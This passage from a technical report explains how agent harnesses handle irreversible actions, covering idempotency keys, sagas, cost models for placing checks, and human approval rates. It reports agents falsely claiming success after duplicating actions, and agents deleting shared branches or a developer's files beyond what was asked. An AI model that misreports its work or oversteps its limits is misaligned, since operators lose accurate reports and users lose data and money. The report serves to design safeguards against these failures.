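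The third row shows the drawback of treating a missing verdict as a reason to stop. All 90 results were correct, but no later step could start, because the new processes couldn't reconstruct the missing verdicts. Somebody would have to compare each result with its approval before work could resume. If the data and the journal are in the same database, one transaction could save both and remove this gap. That isn't possible when the data is on somebody else's server.

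A saved verdict can also go out of date, just as an approval can. EffectMatch might confirm an issue's title on Monday, and a colleague may change it before the next step runs on Wednesday. In the recovery tests, a saved success counted only if the saved data matched it. A harness that works with remote services can similarly repeat the readback just before the next step.

The journal has no effect on programs that don't read it. If the clinic's billing software takes new appointments straight from the database every night, it will bill a patient for an appointment the agent created by mistake, even if the journal lists that appointment as rejected. The operator has to make the billing software read the journal too, or have the agent write appointments to a separate table until they pass the check.

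## Repairing effects that are already permanent

Suppose the clinic's billing software has already charged a patient $80 for the appointment that the agent created by mistake. Stopping later steps won't return the money, so somebody has to repair the damage. That takes four steps:

1. Establish what happened. The harness queries the appointment book, the payment service and the outgoing mail for effects of the mistake. The agent's own account is poor evidence. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, found that agents reported success in 90 percent of the simulated tasks in which they had performed an action twice.
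2. Stop the steps that depend on the mistake, such as a claim to the patient's insurer. This can come first if the investigation is slow.
3. Choose a repair. Restoring a saved state suits a private record that nobody has used or edited since, because a restore can erase later work. Compensation suits an effect that a further action can offset, as a refund offsets the charge. If the outcome is still unknown, or the agent lacks the authority to repair it, the case should go to a person.
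4. Verify the repair. The harness reads the payment records again to confirm that the patient received one refund of $80, and checks that the appointment is gone.

### When the reply to a payment disappears

The first step is hardest when nobody knows whether the action took place. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from faults in 36 business workflows, describes a case where a payment service takes the money but the network drops the response, so the agent gets only a timeout.

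A timeout fits at least three situations, and the agent can't tell them apart:

| What really happened | Retry at once | Read back, and retry if no payment appears | Retry with the same unique key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived | One payment | One payment | One payment |
| The payment went through and the reply disappeared | Two payments | One payment, if the records are up to date | One payment |
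| The request is still on its way | Two payments | Two payments | One payment |

Giving up avoids a second payment but leaves the first row unpaid.

Li tested nine models in a simulation of six services, including billing, email and support tickets, and told them to perform every action exactly once. The six strongest models usually checked whether an action had happened before retrying it. When the action had succeeded and only the reply was lost, they duplicated it in 0.5 percent of runs, compared with 18 percent for two weaker models. But when the original request was still on its way, the strong models duplicated the action in 56 percent of runs, because their check found nothing and they sent the request again.

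Software between the agent and the service can make this worse, because many programs automatically retry timed-out requests without notifying the model. When Li added such retries, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent.

An agent can also wait before it reads back. This is safe if somebody knows the longest time a request can take, but Li proves that without such a limit, no method based on checking alone is reliable. Take any method that always completes the payment within a time *T* when the original request never arrived. To do that, it has to send the request again by *T*. Now suppose the original is merely slow and takes effect after a delay *δ*, and that the records take a further *λ* to show a new payment. If

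*δ* > *T* + *λ*,

every readback up to *T* is as empty as it would be if the request had never arrived. The method therefore sends the request again, and the customer pays twice.

Li measured what waiting costs. In one test, slow requests always took effect after 90 seconds. In another, the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours. The harness counted the wait from the original request, allowed for any known delay in the records, and then read back:

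| Method | Exactly once, 90-second delay | Exactly once, varying delay | Average simulated time, varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special handling | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Unique keys, attached by the harness | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Waiting works very well when the delay is short and known, and it even outperformed keys in the first test. When the delay is unpredictable, waiting is slow and still unreliable.

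### Request keys and their limits

An idempotency key is a unique identifier that the sender attaches to a request and repeats on every retry. A service that supports these keys executes a request at most once per key and answers repeats with the original result, so the agent can retry without knowing what happened to the first attempt. In Li's simulation, offering keys on every action that lacked protection against repeats reduced duplicates from 28 to 4 percent without changing the models.

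The first attempt has to include a key, and every retry has to reuse it. Li counted 432 retries of slow requests that reused the original key, and none produced a duplicate. Of 56 retries where the first attempt had no key, 68 percent produced a duplicate. In two more cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both times the action happened twice.

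The harness should therefore create the key and tie it to the intended payment. Computing the key from the text of the request is risky because the model may word the request differently when it retries, and Wang and colleagues point out that the new key may then not match the old one. Saving the original request and resending it is safer still.

Keys can also expire. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats an expired key as no protection, so a retry that was safe earlier may be unsafe once the key expires. The paper's software keeps a list of every situation that still fits the evidence and blocks an action if it would add a violation in any of them, however unlikely. For a payment without a valid key, it blocks the retry until the evidence rules out a second payment.

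Within these limits, the software can suggest what to do next. Zhu and colleagues gave two small models the same 29 recovery problems, with and without such suggestions. The models safely completed 30 of 58 attempts with suggestions and 9 of 58 without. In a separate comparison without language models, simple rules and the planner each completed 28 of 37 cases, but the rules used far less computing. An operator may therefore need only a good set of rules. The tests gave the software a list of all the ways each service could behave, which real operators rarely have.

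Only a person can settle some cases. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the handoff to that person include the exact requests, the effects known to have occurred, the possibilities still open, the remaining work and the next actions the person may take. A message such as "Payment failed, please check" would encourage the person to pay again.

Asking for help early can work better than checking badly. In Li's tests, the strong models duplicated actions less often when the service offered no readback (13 percent) than when it offered a reliable one (28 percent). Without a readback, they usually asked the simulated operator, who could inspect what had happened. A real employee may have to phone the bank to find out.

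### Why restoring an agent can repeat its actions

A crash can create the same uncertainty even if the reply arrived. Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint of the agent at 2:00, the agent pays an invoice at 2:01, and the program crashes at 2:02. The harness then restores the 2:00 checkpoint, which records the invoice as unpaid, so the agent pays it again.

The agent is behaving correctly given what it remembers. The fault is in the harness, which restored the agent's memory to its state two minutes earlier but left the bank's records unchanged. Wang and colleagues note that restored agents can repeat payments this way, and that agent frameworks often keep no record of which effects they have already released.

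*Resume Means Resume* (2026) measured a similar failure in a workflow framework that, according to its documentation, would not repeat completed work. The first step finished and the framework saved a checkpoint, then the second step failed. After restoring the checkpoint, the framework ran the first step again. Its own counter ended at 11, the correct value if each step had run once, so inspecting only the framework's state would not have revealed the error. A separate count of outside effects showed that the first step had run twice.

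The harness therefore needs to record released effects in a log that a restore doesn't rewind. It writes the request and its key to the log before sending the request, and adds the reply afterwards. After a crash, it reads the log before letting the agent continue. If the log contains the bank's confirmation, the harness gives the agent that confirmation instead of sending the payment again.

As with a queued message, a crash just after the payment can leave the log with a request but no outcome. *Nexus* (2026), which describes software for running agents, tested a crash at this point. In the runs with a guarded log, the software paused, and no further effect occurred until the caller explicitly asked for a retry. The log doesn't record what the bank did, but the missing outcome is a sign that somebody needs to find out, or that the harness should resend the request with the same key.

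A restore may also leave the original problem in place. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. In 35 of them, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough. In 56, the fault was in something like the plan or the task description, so the restored agent would have made the same error again. Almost none of the 95 runs changed a shared system, so the figures don't measure how often a restored agent repeats an outside effect.

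### Undoing several steps with a saga

A task often fails after some of its steps have succeeded. For example, an agent might book a flight for $300 and a hotel for $200, then find that no rental car is available. The traveler no longer wants either booking, but both are permanent.

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced the standard method for this, the saga, in 1987. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply it to language-model agents. A saga splits a long task into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ that commit separately, and pairs each step with a compensation *C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₙ. If step *j* fails, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order:

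*T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ₋₁, *C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₁.

For the trip, the sequence is:

1. Book the flight (*T*₁).
2. Book the hotel (*T*₂).
3. Try to book the car (*T*₃), which fails.
4. Cancel the hotel (*C*₂), for a full refund of $200.
5. Cancel the flight (*C*₁), for a refund of $250 after a $50 fee.

The traveler ends up with no trip and $50 less than before. The saga has worked as intended, because it is designed to reach an acceptable state and can't guarantee a return to the original one.

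The order matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the hotel gave a discount to the airline's passengers, cancelling the flight first could raise the room's price before the agent cancels the room. Chang and Geng's system also records these dependencies, so it can work out which later steps a failure affects.

The formula assumes that the car booking definitely failed. If the request only timed out, the booking may have gone through, and canceling the flight and hotel would then leave the traveler with only a car. The harness has to find out whether the car was booked before it starts compensating.

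### Who supplies the compensation

Somebody has to know that "cancel flight" compensates for "book flight", and that the cancellation needs the confirmation number from the booking. Three systems get this knowledge in different ways:

| System | Who supplies the way back | When |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A language model | While it writes the workflow, before the first step runs |
| Robust Agent Compensation | The developer or the tool's supplier, or a language model if neither has | In advance where possible, otherwise after a failure |
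| STRATUS | An undo agent, which returns the system to a safe state | After an attempted repair fails |

Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on planning problems such as coordinating a wedding, and report that it kept plans more consistent after disruptions than language models working alone. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) object that a model may choose the wrong compensation or give it the wrong inputs. Their system, RAC, logs every tool call. When a call fails, ordinary code retries it if the error seems temporary, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally compensates for the completed calls in reverse order. RAC still relies on a language model to choose the compensation for a tool call when nobody has defined one.

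Perera and colleagues compared the systems on simulated customer-service tasks. On airline tasks, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded 97 percent of the time, against 82 percent for a plain agent. These figures count an agent as successful even if it declined the task, as long as it left no side effects. On telecom tasks, SagaLLM succeeded 100 percent of the time and RAC 99 percent, but SagaLLM fully completed only 2 percent of the tasks, compared with 99 percent for RAC.

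In the most relevant test, an agent has to book flights for three people, one at a time, in a system that always rejects the third booking. The agent then has to cancel the first two. RAC managed this in 2 of 3 runs, SagaLLM in 1, and a plain agent in none, with or without written instructions to clean up after failures. With a stronger model, all four arrangements failed every run. Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could run it. Three runs are also too few to rank the systems, but they do show that all of them can fail to cancel two bookings.

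A system can also perform too many compensations. In another problem, which had no solution, SagaLLM kept replanning and performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. In a real booking system, each of those could have incurred a fee, so a harness should limit the number of compensations as well as actions.

A more worrying weakness of RAC is that it treats a tool as having no side effects whenever it finds no compensation for that tool. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a command that prints text on the screen. Printing can't be undone, and raising an error each time would disrupt ordinary work. But sending an email has no compensation either, and RAC would treat it as harmless too. Waghmare and Sufi's rule, which treats an unrated call as irreversible, is the safer default. An operator can avoid most of the disruption by listing the harmless tools.

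RAC first responds to a failure by retrying, which also carries the risk described earlier. A timeout looks like a temporary failure even when the payment has gone through, so payment tools need idempotency keys before an operator adds them to such a system.

STRATUS repairs faults in cloud software. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), it has separate agents for detecting, diagnosing and fixing a fault, and follows a "no-regression" rule that a failed fix must not leave the system worse than before. If a fix fails, STRATUS can return to a safe state. On two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, it fixed faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. That figure measures successful fixes, so it doesn't show how often the return to a safe state worked. The rule also depends on how "worse" is measured. For example, restarting a shop's servers might empty every customer's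 shopping cart without changing the error rate.

### What a rollback cannot repair

Few research systems offer any way to undo an agent's changes. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. They found that 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, while 27 included some form of rollback. Some of those 27 only correct the agent's own memory, while others compensate for a half-finished task or undo an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues conclude that undoing outside effects is even rarer than rollback in general. The survey covers research, so it doesn't show how many commercial products have an undo function.

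A good rollback makes many mistakes easy to reverse, which lets people give an agent more freedom with drafts, files and test systems. But a rollback for every tool would not make an agent safe, because a rollback can't, for example, make someone forget a patient's diagnosis. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that operators identify in advance the actions nobody can compensate for, and that an agent need explicit permission for each.

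Outsiders may also have acted on the effect before it is reversed. If an agent orders 500 custom parts instead of 50, the supplier may accept a cancellation the next day but have already bought the steel. Somebody has to pay for it, and that cost won't appear in the agent's log.

Harm can also occur before the repair. If an agent charges a customer twice on Monday and refunds one payment on Wednesday, the accounts balance, but the customer's rent payment may have bounced on Tuesday. Li therefore counts a duplicate charge as a failure even if the agent later refunds it. A test that compares only the starting and final balances would miss the duplicate charge.

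A compensation can fail too. If cancelling the hotel returns an error, RAC's published procedure stops and reports the problem, which leaves the flight booked. A refund can time out like any other payment, and Zhu and colleagues treat the timeout as a new unknown outcome. The harness shouldn't record the refund as complete, or send it again without a key, until it has confirmed the outcome.

Repair is even harder when other agents have built on the change. If one agent creates a customer record and another attaches an order to it, deleting the record would damage the second agent's work. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier and attaching it to every change the task makes in every system. The harness could then find and undo one task's changes without undoing another's. This works only in systems that record the identifier, and somebody still has to decide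 what happens to the order.

Finally, the agent may lack permission to perform the compensation. A shop might let an agent charge cards but reserve refunds for managers, because refunds are a common route for fraud. In Tallam's design, permission to take an action includes permission to compensate for it if the conditions for the action no longer hold. This avoids a delay when something goes wrong, but it could give the agent a broad power to issue refunds. Zhu and colleagues instead check a compensation like any other action. A narrow permission would meet both concerns by letting the agent refund only a charge it made itself, once, up to the original amount and to the original card. The operator has to grant this permission before the agent makes its first charge, since a manager may not be available when the first refund is due.

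## Deciding where the checks and the human approval go

A later check is based on more evidence, but repair may recover only part of the loss. A rough calculation helps weigh the extra evidence against the loss that repair may not recover.

### What each position costs

Suppose an action does harm with probability *p*, and the harm costs *L* if nobody catches it. A check before the action runs catches a share *b* of the harmful cases. A check of the actual effects catches a larger share, *a*. If the effects are already permanent by then, each repair costs *K* and recovers a share *r* of the loss. Leaving out false alarms, and assuming that every check costs the same to run, the expected cost per action is:

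| Where the check goes | Expected cost per action |
|---|---|
| Before the action runs | *pL*(1 − *b*) |
| After commit | *pL*(1 − *ar*) + *paK* |
| While the effects are held | *pL*(1 − *a*) + the cost of the delay |

Take an agent that orders parts from a supplier. The following figures are assumptions for illustration, not measurements. One order in 100 is harmful (*p* = 1%), a harmful order loses $10,000, *b* is 0.6, *a* is 0.95, and a repair costs $200 in staff time. With no check at all, the average loss is $100 per order. With one check, it is:

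- **Before the order goes out:** $100 × 0.4 = $40.
- **After commit, if the supplier usually accepts cancellations (*r* = 0.9):** $100 × 0.145 + $1.90 = $16.40.
- **After commit, if the supplier starts cutting steel at once (*r* = 0.3):** $100 × 0.715 + $1.90 = $73.40.
- **While the supplier holds the order as a draft:** $100 × 0.05 = $5, plus the delay.

The agent and the checks are the same for both suppliers, but checking after commit is much better than checking beforehand for one supplier and much worse for the other. The two positions cost the same when *r* = *b*/*a* + *K*/*L*, which is about 0.65 here. An operator who expects to recover less than about 65 percent of a loss should prefer the early check, even though it misses 40 percent of the harmful orders.

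Holding the order is the cheapest choice unless the delay is expensive. An automatic comparison that takes 30 milliseconds costs almost nothing. But if the draft waits overnight for a manager, a machine may stand idle in the morning at a cost of $50. Holding then costs $55 per order, and the early check is cheaper.

The calculation leaves out several things that can reverse the answer, including how large a single loss could be. A 1 percent chance of losing $10,000 has the same average cost as a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $10 million, but only the second could bankrupt a small company. If the operator could not absorb a single large loss, it should limit the largest possible loss regardless of the average.

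Errors can also be correlated. If an operator checks each order beforehand and again as a draft, and the two checks miss harms independently, only 2 percent get past both and the cost falls to $2. If the first check misses every harm that the second misses, the first check adds nothing and the cost stays at $5. Losses can be correlated too, as when many agents buy from one supplier at once.

The share *r* is usually a guess. If it is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, checking after commit costs $44.90 on average, which is more than checking beforehand. An operator who assumed 0.9 would wrongly check after commit. Trying the undo on a test order is a cheap way to find out what *r* is.

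False alarms matter as well. A check that wrongly stops one harmless order in ten, at $50 each time, adds about $5 per order.

### What waiting is worth

Comparing average outcomes also misses another disadvantage of acting at once, which economists worked out for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if left alone. They found that someone who replaces the uncertain future with its average will undervalue keeping the land, because development prevents them from choosing later with better information. Claude Henry published a paper on the same effect that year.

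A short derivation appears in Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Let *θ* stand for whatever is still unknown, *B*(0, *θ*) for the future benefit if the land is left alone, and *B*(1, *θ*) for the benefit if somebody develops it. A person who will learn *θ* before choosing can expect E[max{*B*(0, *θ*), *B*(1, *θ*)}]. A person who has to choose on averages can expect only the larger of the two averages. The difference is the option value:

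E[max{*B*(0, *θ*), *B*(1, *θ*)}] − max{E[*B*(0, *θ*)], E[*B*(1, *θ*)]} ≥ 0.

It is never negative, because a choice made after learning *θ* is on average at least as good as one made before.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent deciding whether to email customers a special offer at eleven o'clock. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the price is right and the offer earns $1,000, and a 10 percent chance that the price is wrong and honoring it loses $5,000. Sending now is worth $900 − $500 = $400 on average, so under a rule based on averages, the agent would send the email. But the sales team publishes the day's confirmed prices at noon. If the harness waits and sends the offer only if the price is right, the expected value is $900. Waiting to check the price is therefore worth $500 more than sending now, minus whatever the hour's delay costs.

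If no price list is due at noon, the hour of waiting is wasted. Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. The OECD also lists the chance to gather new information as a condition for this, along with uncertainty and irreversibility.

Irreversibility also doesn't mean that the agent should never act. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defend the 1974 result against that reading. They argue that irreversibility lowers the benefit of acting, which the decision-maker still weighs against the cost as usual. If an hour's delay would lose $600 in sales, the agent should send the offer at eleven and accept the risk.

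### Send delays and small first batches

Some harnesses delay every outgoing message by a few minutes. The delay helps only if something could happen in that time to reveal a problem with the message. For example, a customer might write again to correct the request, a slower check might finish, or a colleague might read the outbox. Before setting a delay, an operator should be able to name the event that would lead to cancelling the message and say how soon it usually happens.

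A delay of any length can't reveal how the recipients will react. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, where information arrives whether or not anybody acts, from dependent learning, where only the action itself produces the information. In their examples, a company finds out whether there is oil off the California coast by drilling exploratory wells, but biologists can study a plant's medicinal properties without anyone clearing the forest. When learning depends on acting, uncertainty becomes a reason to act on a small scale.

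An agent's small-scale test of an action is usually a first batch, which has to be large enough to reveal mistakes. Suppose an offer to 10,000 customers contains a mistake that one reader in 100 would report. If the agent first sends it to 50 people, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent, so getting no reports is weak evidence that the offer is fine. With 300 people the chance is about 95 percent. The harness also has to wait long enough for complaints to arrive, and somebody has to read them. The first 300 customers should resemble the rest, because a batch of domestic customers won't reveal that the offer is illegal abroad.

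Acting in batches doesn't help when a single instance does all the harm, such as telling an employer about a patient's diagnosis. Batches also shouldn't replace a simpler check. If the agent could find out whether a price is right by querying the price list, testing it on 300 customers is hard to defend.

An operator can release the agent itself in stages for the same reason. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends this, with limits on who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. It describes how GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, introduced coding agents in October 2025. At first only GovTech's own staff could use them, on low-risk systems and without connections to Model Context Protocol servers. GovTech found that people were spending too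 much effort on approvals, which it probably couldn't have learned by postponing the launch. It then let users run agents in sandboxes where some commands need no approval.

### When the harm shows late and nobody can undo it

The hardest actions to handle are those whose harm shows only after it is permanent, such as the address change that notifies every contact on an order. A person who sees only the request can't predict the harm either, but they can decide whether the risk is worth taking. The approval screen should therefore show how large the loss could be and how many people the action would reach.

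Changing the tool is better if the operator controls it. A developer could add a draft mode, a cancellation window, or a setting that turns the notifications off. Somebody can then inspect or undo the action, so the ordinary checks work again.

If the tool can't be changed, a spending cap limits the loss. In the parts example, a cap of $500 per order would reduce the average loss from $100 to at most $5 even with no check, though the agent could then place only small orders. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, that works under a cap on the total bank transfer. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources sets the cap at base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything above it. This wouldn't stop the agent from paying the right amount to the wrong account, so the account details need their own check. A cap on single actions also needs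 a running total, because many small actions can add up to a large loss.

The remaining option is for the agent to refuse the task. Dayos, a company that sells business automation, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent doesn't handle the riskiest tenth, which includes security changes and the release of software to live systems. Refused tasks go to a person, who may be just as unable to predict the outcome. Refusing makes the most sense when that person knows something the agent doesn't, or can make the change slowly and watch what happens.

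### How many approvals a rule asks for

Human attention is limited, so an operator needs to know how often a rule will interrupt people. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a default for each of their reversibility classes. An agent may make restorable changes and report them afterwards. It should ask before making compensable changes unless they fit within a pre-approved budget, and ask every time before making changes that are hard to recover from. It should never take an irreversible action without explicit authorization.

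Waghmare and Sufi tested whether this produces fewer prompts than a crude rule that asks for approval before every write. They took 2,158 recorded agent runs from two benchmarks and counted the calls at which each rule would have triggered a prompt. Their version included their rule on calls that could send data out after the agent has read any. The runs included 1,209 ordinary tasks and 29 runs in which an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible.

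| Rule | Approval points in 1,209 ordinary runs | Attack actions it would have paused, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask before every write | 1,895 | 18 |
| Ask according to reversibility, with the rule on sending data | 1,904 | 29 |

Sorting by reversibility produced nine more approval prompts than the simple rule. It averaged about 1.6 prompts per run, or more than one for every five calls. Saving copies of files so that edits could be undone removed only one prompt from the ordinary runs, because few of the recorded writes were file edits that qualified.

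The reversibility rule paused 11 more attacks, but only because it treated a visit to a web page as a way to leak data. When Waghmare and Sufi treated these visits as ordinary reads, the number of paused attacks fell back to 18. All the runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nobody answered the prompts, so the replay measures interruptions, not prevented harm. The replay also left out the pre-approved budget for compensable actions, which is the part of the policy most likely to reduce interruptions.

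Irreversible actions may be much rarer in practice than the replay suggests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls from customers' software. Only 0.8 percent of the calls, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. If that is right, an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would stop about once in 125 calls, compared with about once in five under the replay's reversibility rule.

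The two figures measure different things. The replay also counted prompts for changes that somebody could compensate for, and its benchmark tasks involve many bookings, orders and messages. Nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, where agents mostly read and edit files. Claude also judged each call from its context, so it would have missed hidden effects. Still, the low figure makes it plausible that a coding agent could ask before every irreversible action without tiring the people who approve them, though an agent that emails customers all day could not.

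Anthropic also found that a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the calls. It treats this figure as an upper bound because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

### How well people answer

Human approval helps only if the person would refuse a bad request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence that they would approve a bad request, because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment without knowing what behavior was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

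The testers refused the commands 13.6 percent of the time. An automatic classifier, which reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. People's refusal rate also fell during a session, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. In the parts example, a reviewer with *b* = 0.136 would leave an average loss of $86.40 per order, a tired reviewer with *b* = 0.05 would leave $95, and a check as good as the classifier would leave $11.

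Adding a person to the classifier would have helped very little. Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, so the two together would have caught 89.6 percent. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people as well.

These results call for caution because Anthropic sells the product whose new default they support, and the paid testers had no code of their own to lose. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant confirmation wears people down but points out that the classifier still missed 11 percent. The dangerous commands were also recognizable from their text. Both a person and a classifier reading the command would do worse when the harm lies in a hidden effect.

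Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those that used the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Frequent prompts also lead people to remove the check. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier study found that newer users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action,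 and should focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

An operator can rely on people to interrupt an agent only if they would notice a problem in time to stop the action. This works well for code, which a person can test and revert before release, but badly for a payment that goes out as soon as the agent decides to make it.

People seem to give larger decisions more thought. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of single permission requests. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, so the figure doesn't measure how many harms people catch. But a plan lets users correct a misunderstanding they couldn't see from any individual command. In an incident Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only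 the copies on their own computer. Only the user can settle that, and the agent could find out with one question before starting work.

### Approval settings in practice

A product's settings don't always follow reversibility. AWS's *Agent guardrail controls* describes a preview version of an agent that analyzes cloud spending. It reads cost data freely and can change other systems in three ways:

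| Action | Asked for in a chat or as a one-off task | Part of a scheduled or event-based automation |
|---|---|---|
| Create an issue in Jira, a task tracker | Needs approval | Approved in advance |
| Comment on a Jira issue | Needs approval | Approved in advance |
| Post a message in Slack, a chat service | No approval | No approval |

A mistaken Jira issue can usually be closed with little harm, but colleagues may read a mistaken Slack message within seconds. If AWS had set approvals by how easily an action can be undone, Slack would have the stricter setting. AWS's choice may still be reasonable for cost reports sent to an internal channel that the user picked, since little can go wrong, but it would be a poor choice for a channel that includes customers. The automations also run without approval when nobody is present, so whoever sets one up should decide in advance what it may write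 and where.

According to IMDA, CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, lets permission to edit files expire at the end of the session, but permission for a shell command can be permanent for a project. That seems backwards, because a shell command can usually do more damage than a file edit. CodeBuddy partly makes up for this by asking for approval again when a later command looks suspicious.

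The Singapore framework recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion, outgoing messages and payments. It also recommends approval for high-stakes decisions and unusual behavior, such as a delivery route twice the normal length. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. Organizations should also track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they answer, since very few refusals or very fast answers may mean that reviewers are approving without reading. A low refusal rate can also mean that the agent is rarely wrong, so organizations should investigate the cause before drawing a conclusion.

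IMDA suggests that the system deny an action by default if no approver can be reached. That is right for most payments, but not for actions where missing a deadline would itself do permanent harm. An operator should choose the fallback for those actions in advance.

Organizations that sort actions into tiers disagree about where each one belongs. Dayos lets its agent handle access requests without an engineer because it considers them fully reversible, and it audits a sample biweekly. Waghmare and Sufi classify every access change as hard to recover from. Their stricter rating is safer for any system with confidential data, because revoking access, though easy, doesn't undo what somebody read before the audit.

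Vallabhaneni and colleagues sort their security agent's actions into three tiers. The agent gathers information freely, takes reversible measures after a second model has checked its reasoning, and needs a person's approval for everything else. The top tier includes disconnecting a computer from the network. Reconnecting it is simple, but the outage could stop a business. The agent must also supply a script that reverses each action it proposes. A missing or implausible script gives the approver useful information, but having a script doesn't prove that the reversal works.

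The European Union's AI Act sets a more general rule. *Article 14* requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, in proportion to their risks, autonomy and context. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, but two people must verify an identification by certain biometric systems before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

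Stopping or overriding an irreversible action helps only before the action is committed. An operator could have a stop button and an attentive supervisor and still give that supervisor no chance to prevent the harm.

### A placement for six tools

The placements below assume a company that runs its own invoice database but depends on outside hotels, banks and email. They would change in other circumstances. For example, the file edit would need a check before it runs if there were no saved copy, and if the bank offered draft transfers, a person could approve the transfer later, with more information.

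| Tool | When harm shows, and what can be undone | Main check | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search application logs | In the returned data; a leaked key can't be recalled | Inspect the result and remove secrets before the model receives it | Not for single searches |
| Edit a file in a private folder | Mostly in the changed file; a saved copy restores it | Confirm the copy exists, run the edit, then test the result | Gets a report afterwards |
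| Mark an invoice as paid in the company's own database | Partly in hidden effects; easy to discard before commit | Run it in an open transaction and compare the changes with the approved outcome | Only if the changes don't match |
| Book a hotel with free cancellation until 6 p.m. | Wrong dates and prices show early; cancelling works until the deadline | Check the details first, then read back the booking well before 6 p.m. | Only above a pre-approved budget |
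| Email an offer to 10,000 customers | Errors in the text show early, reactions only after sending; nobody can unsend it | Hold the text and recipient list in an outbox, then send a first batch and wait for replies | Approves the text and list, and decides whether to continue after the first batch |
| Pay a new vendor by bank transfer | Wrong details show early, non-delivery late; the money may be lost | Check the account and blocklist just before sending, with a unique key, a cap and a running total | Approves the exact amount and account |

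## Testing the arrangement against injected faults and past incidents

The most direct way to test whether each tool's check works is to cause the failures it should stop. Published accidents suggest further tests, but are less useful for judging which harms are common.

### Six faults to inject

These tests need a disposable system without live credentials. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that an agent wiped a developer's real files during such a test.

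For an agent that updates a database and pays invoices, the plan could look like this:

| Fault | How to cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden write | Add a trigger that inserts a notification nobody approved | The harness rejects the result before commit |
| Missing write | Make a trigger drop one of the requested rows | The harness rejects the result before commit |
| Change after approval | Approve a payment, then put the vendor on the blocklist | The harness refuses to pay |
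| Lost reply | Have a fake bank take the payment and return nothing | The fake bank's records show exactly one payment |
| Crash | Stop the harness after the database saves a change but before the harness records its verdict | After a restart, nothing happens twice and dependent steps wait |
| Later edit | Have a colleague edit the same record, then start the undo | The colleague's edit survives |

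If a tool can't hold its effects, the harness passes the first two tests by detecting the mismatch and stopping the next step.

Testers should inject a fault where it would occur in real use, as Zhang and colleagues did when they planted triggers behind unchanged commands. In their business tests, the runtime received the altered data without a label marking it as a fault.

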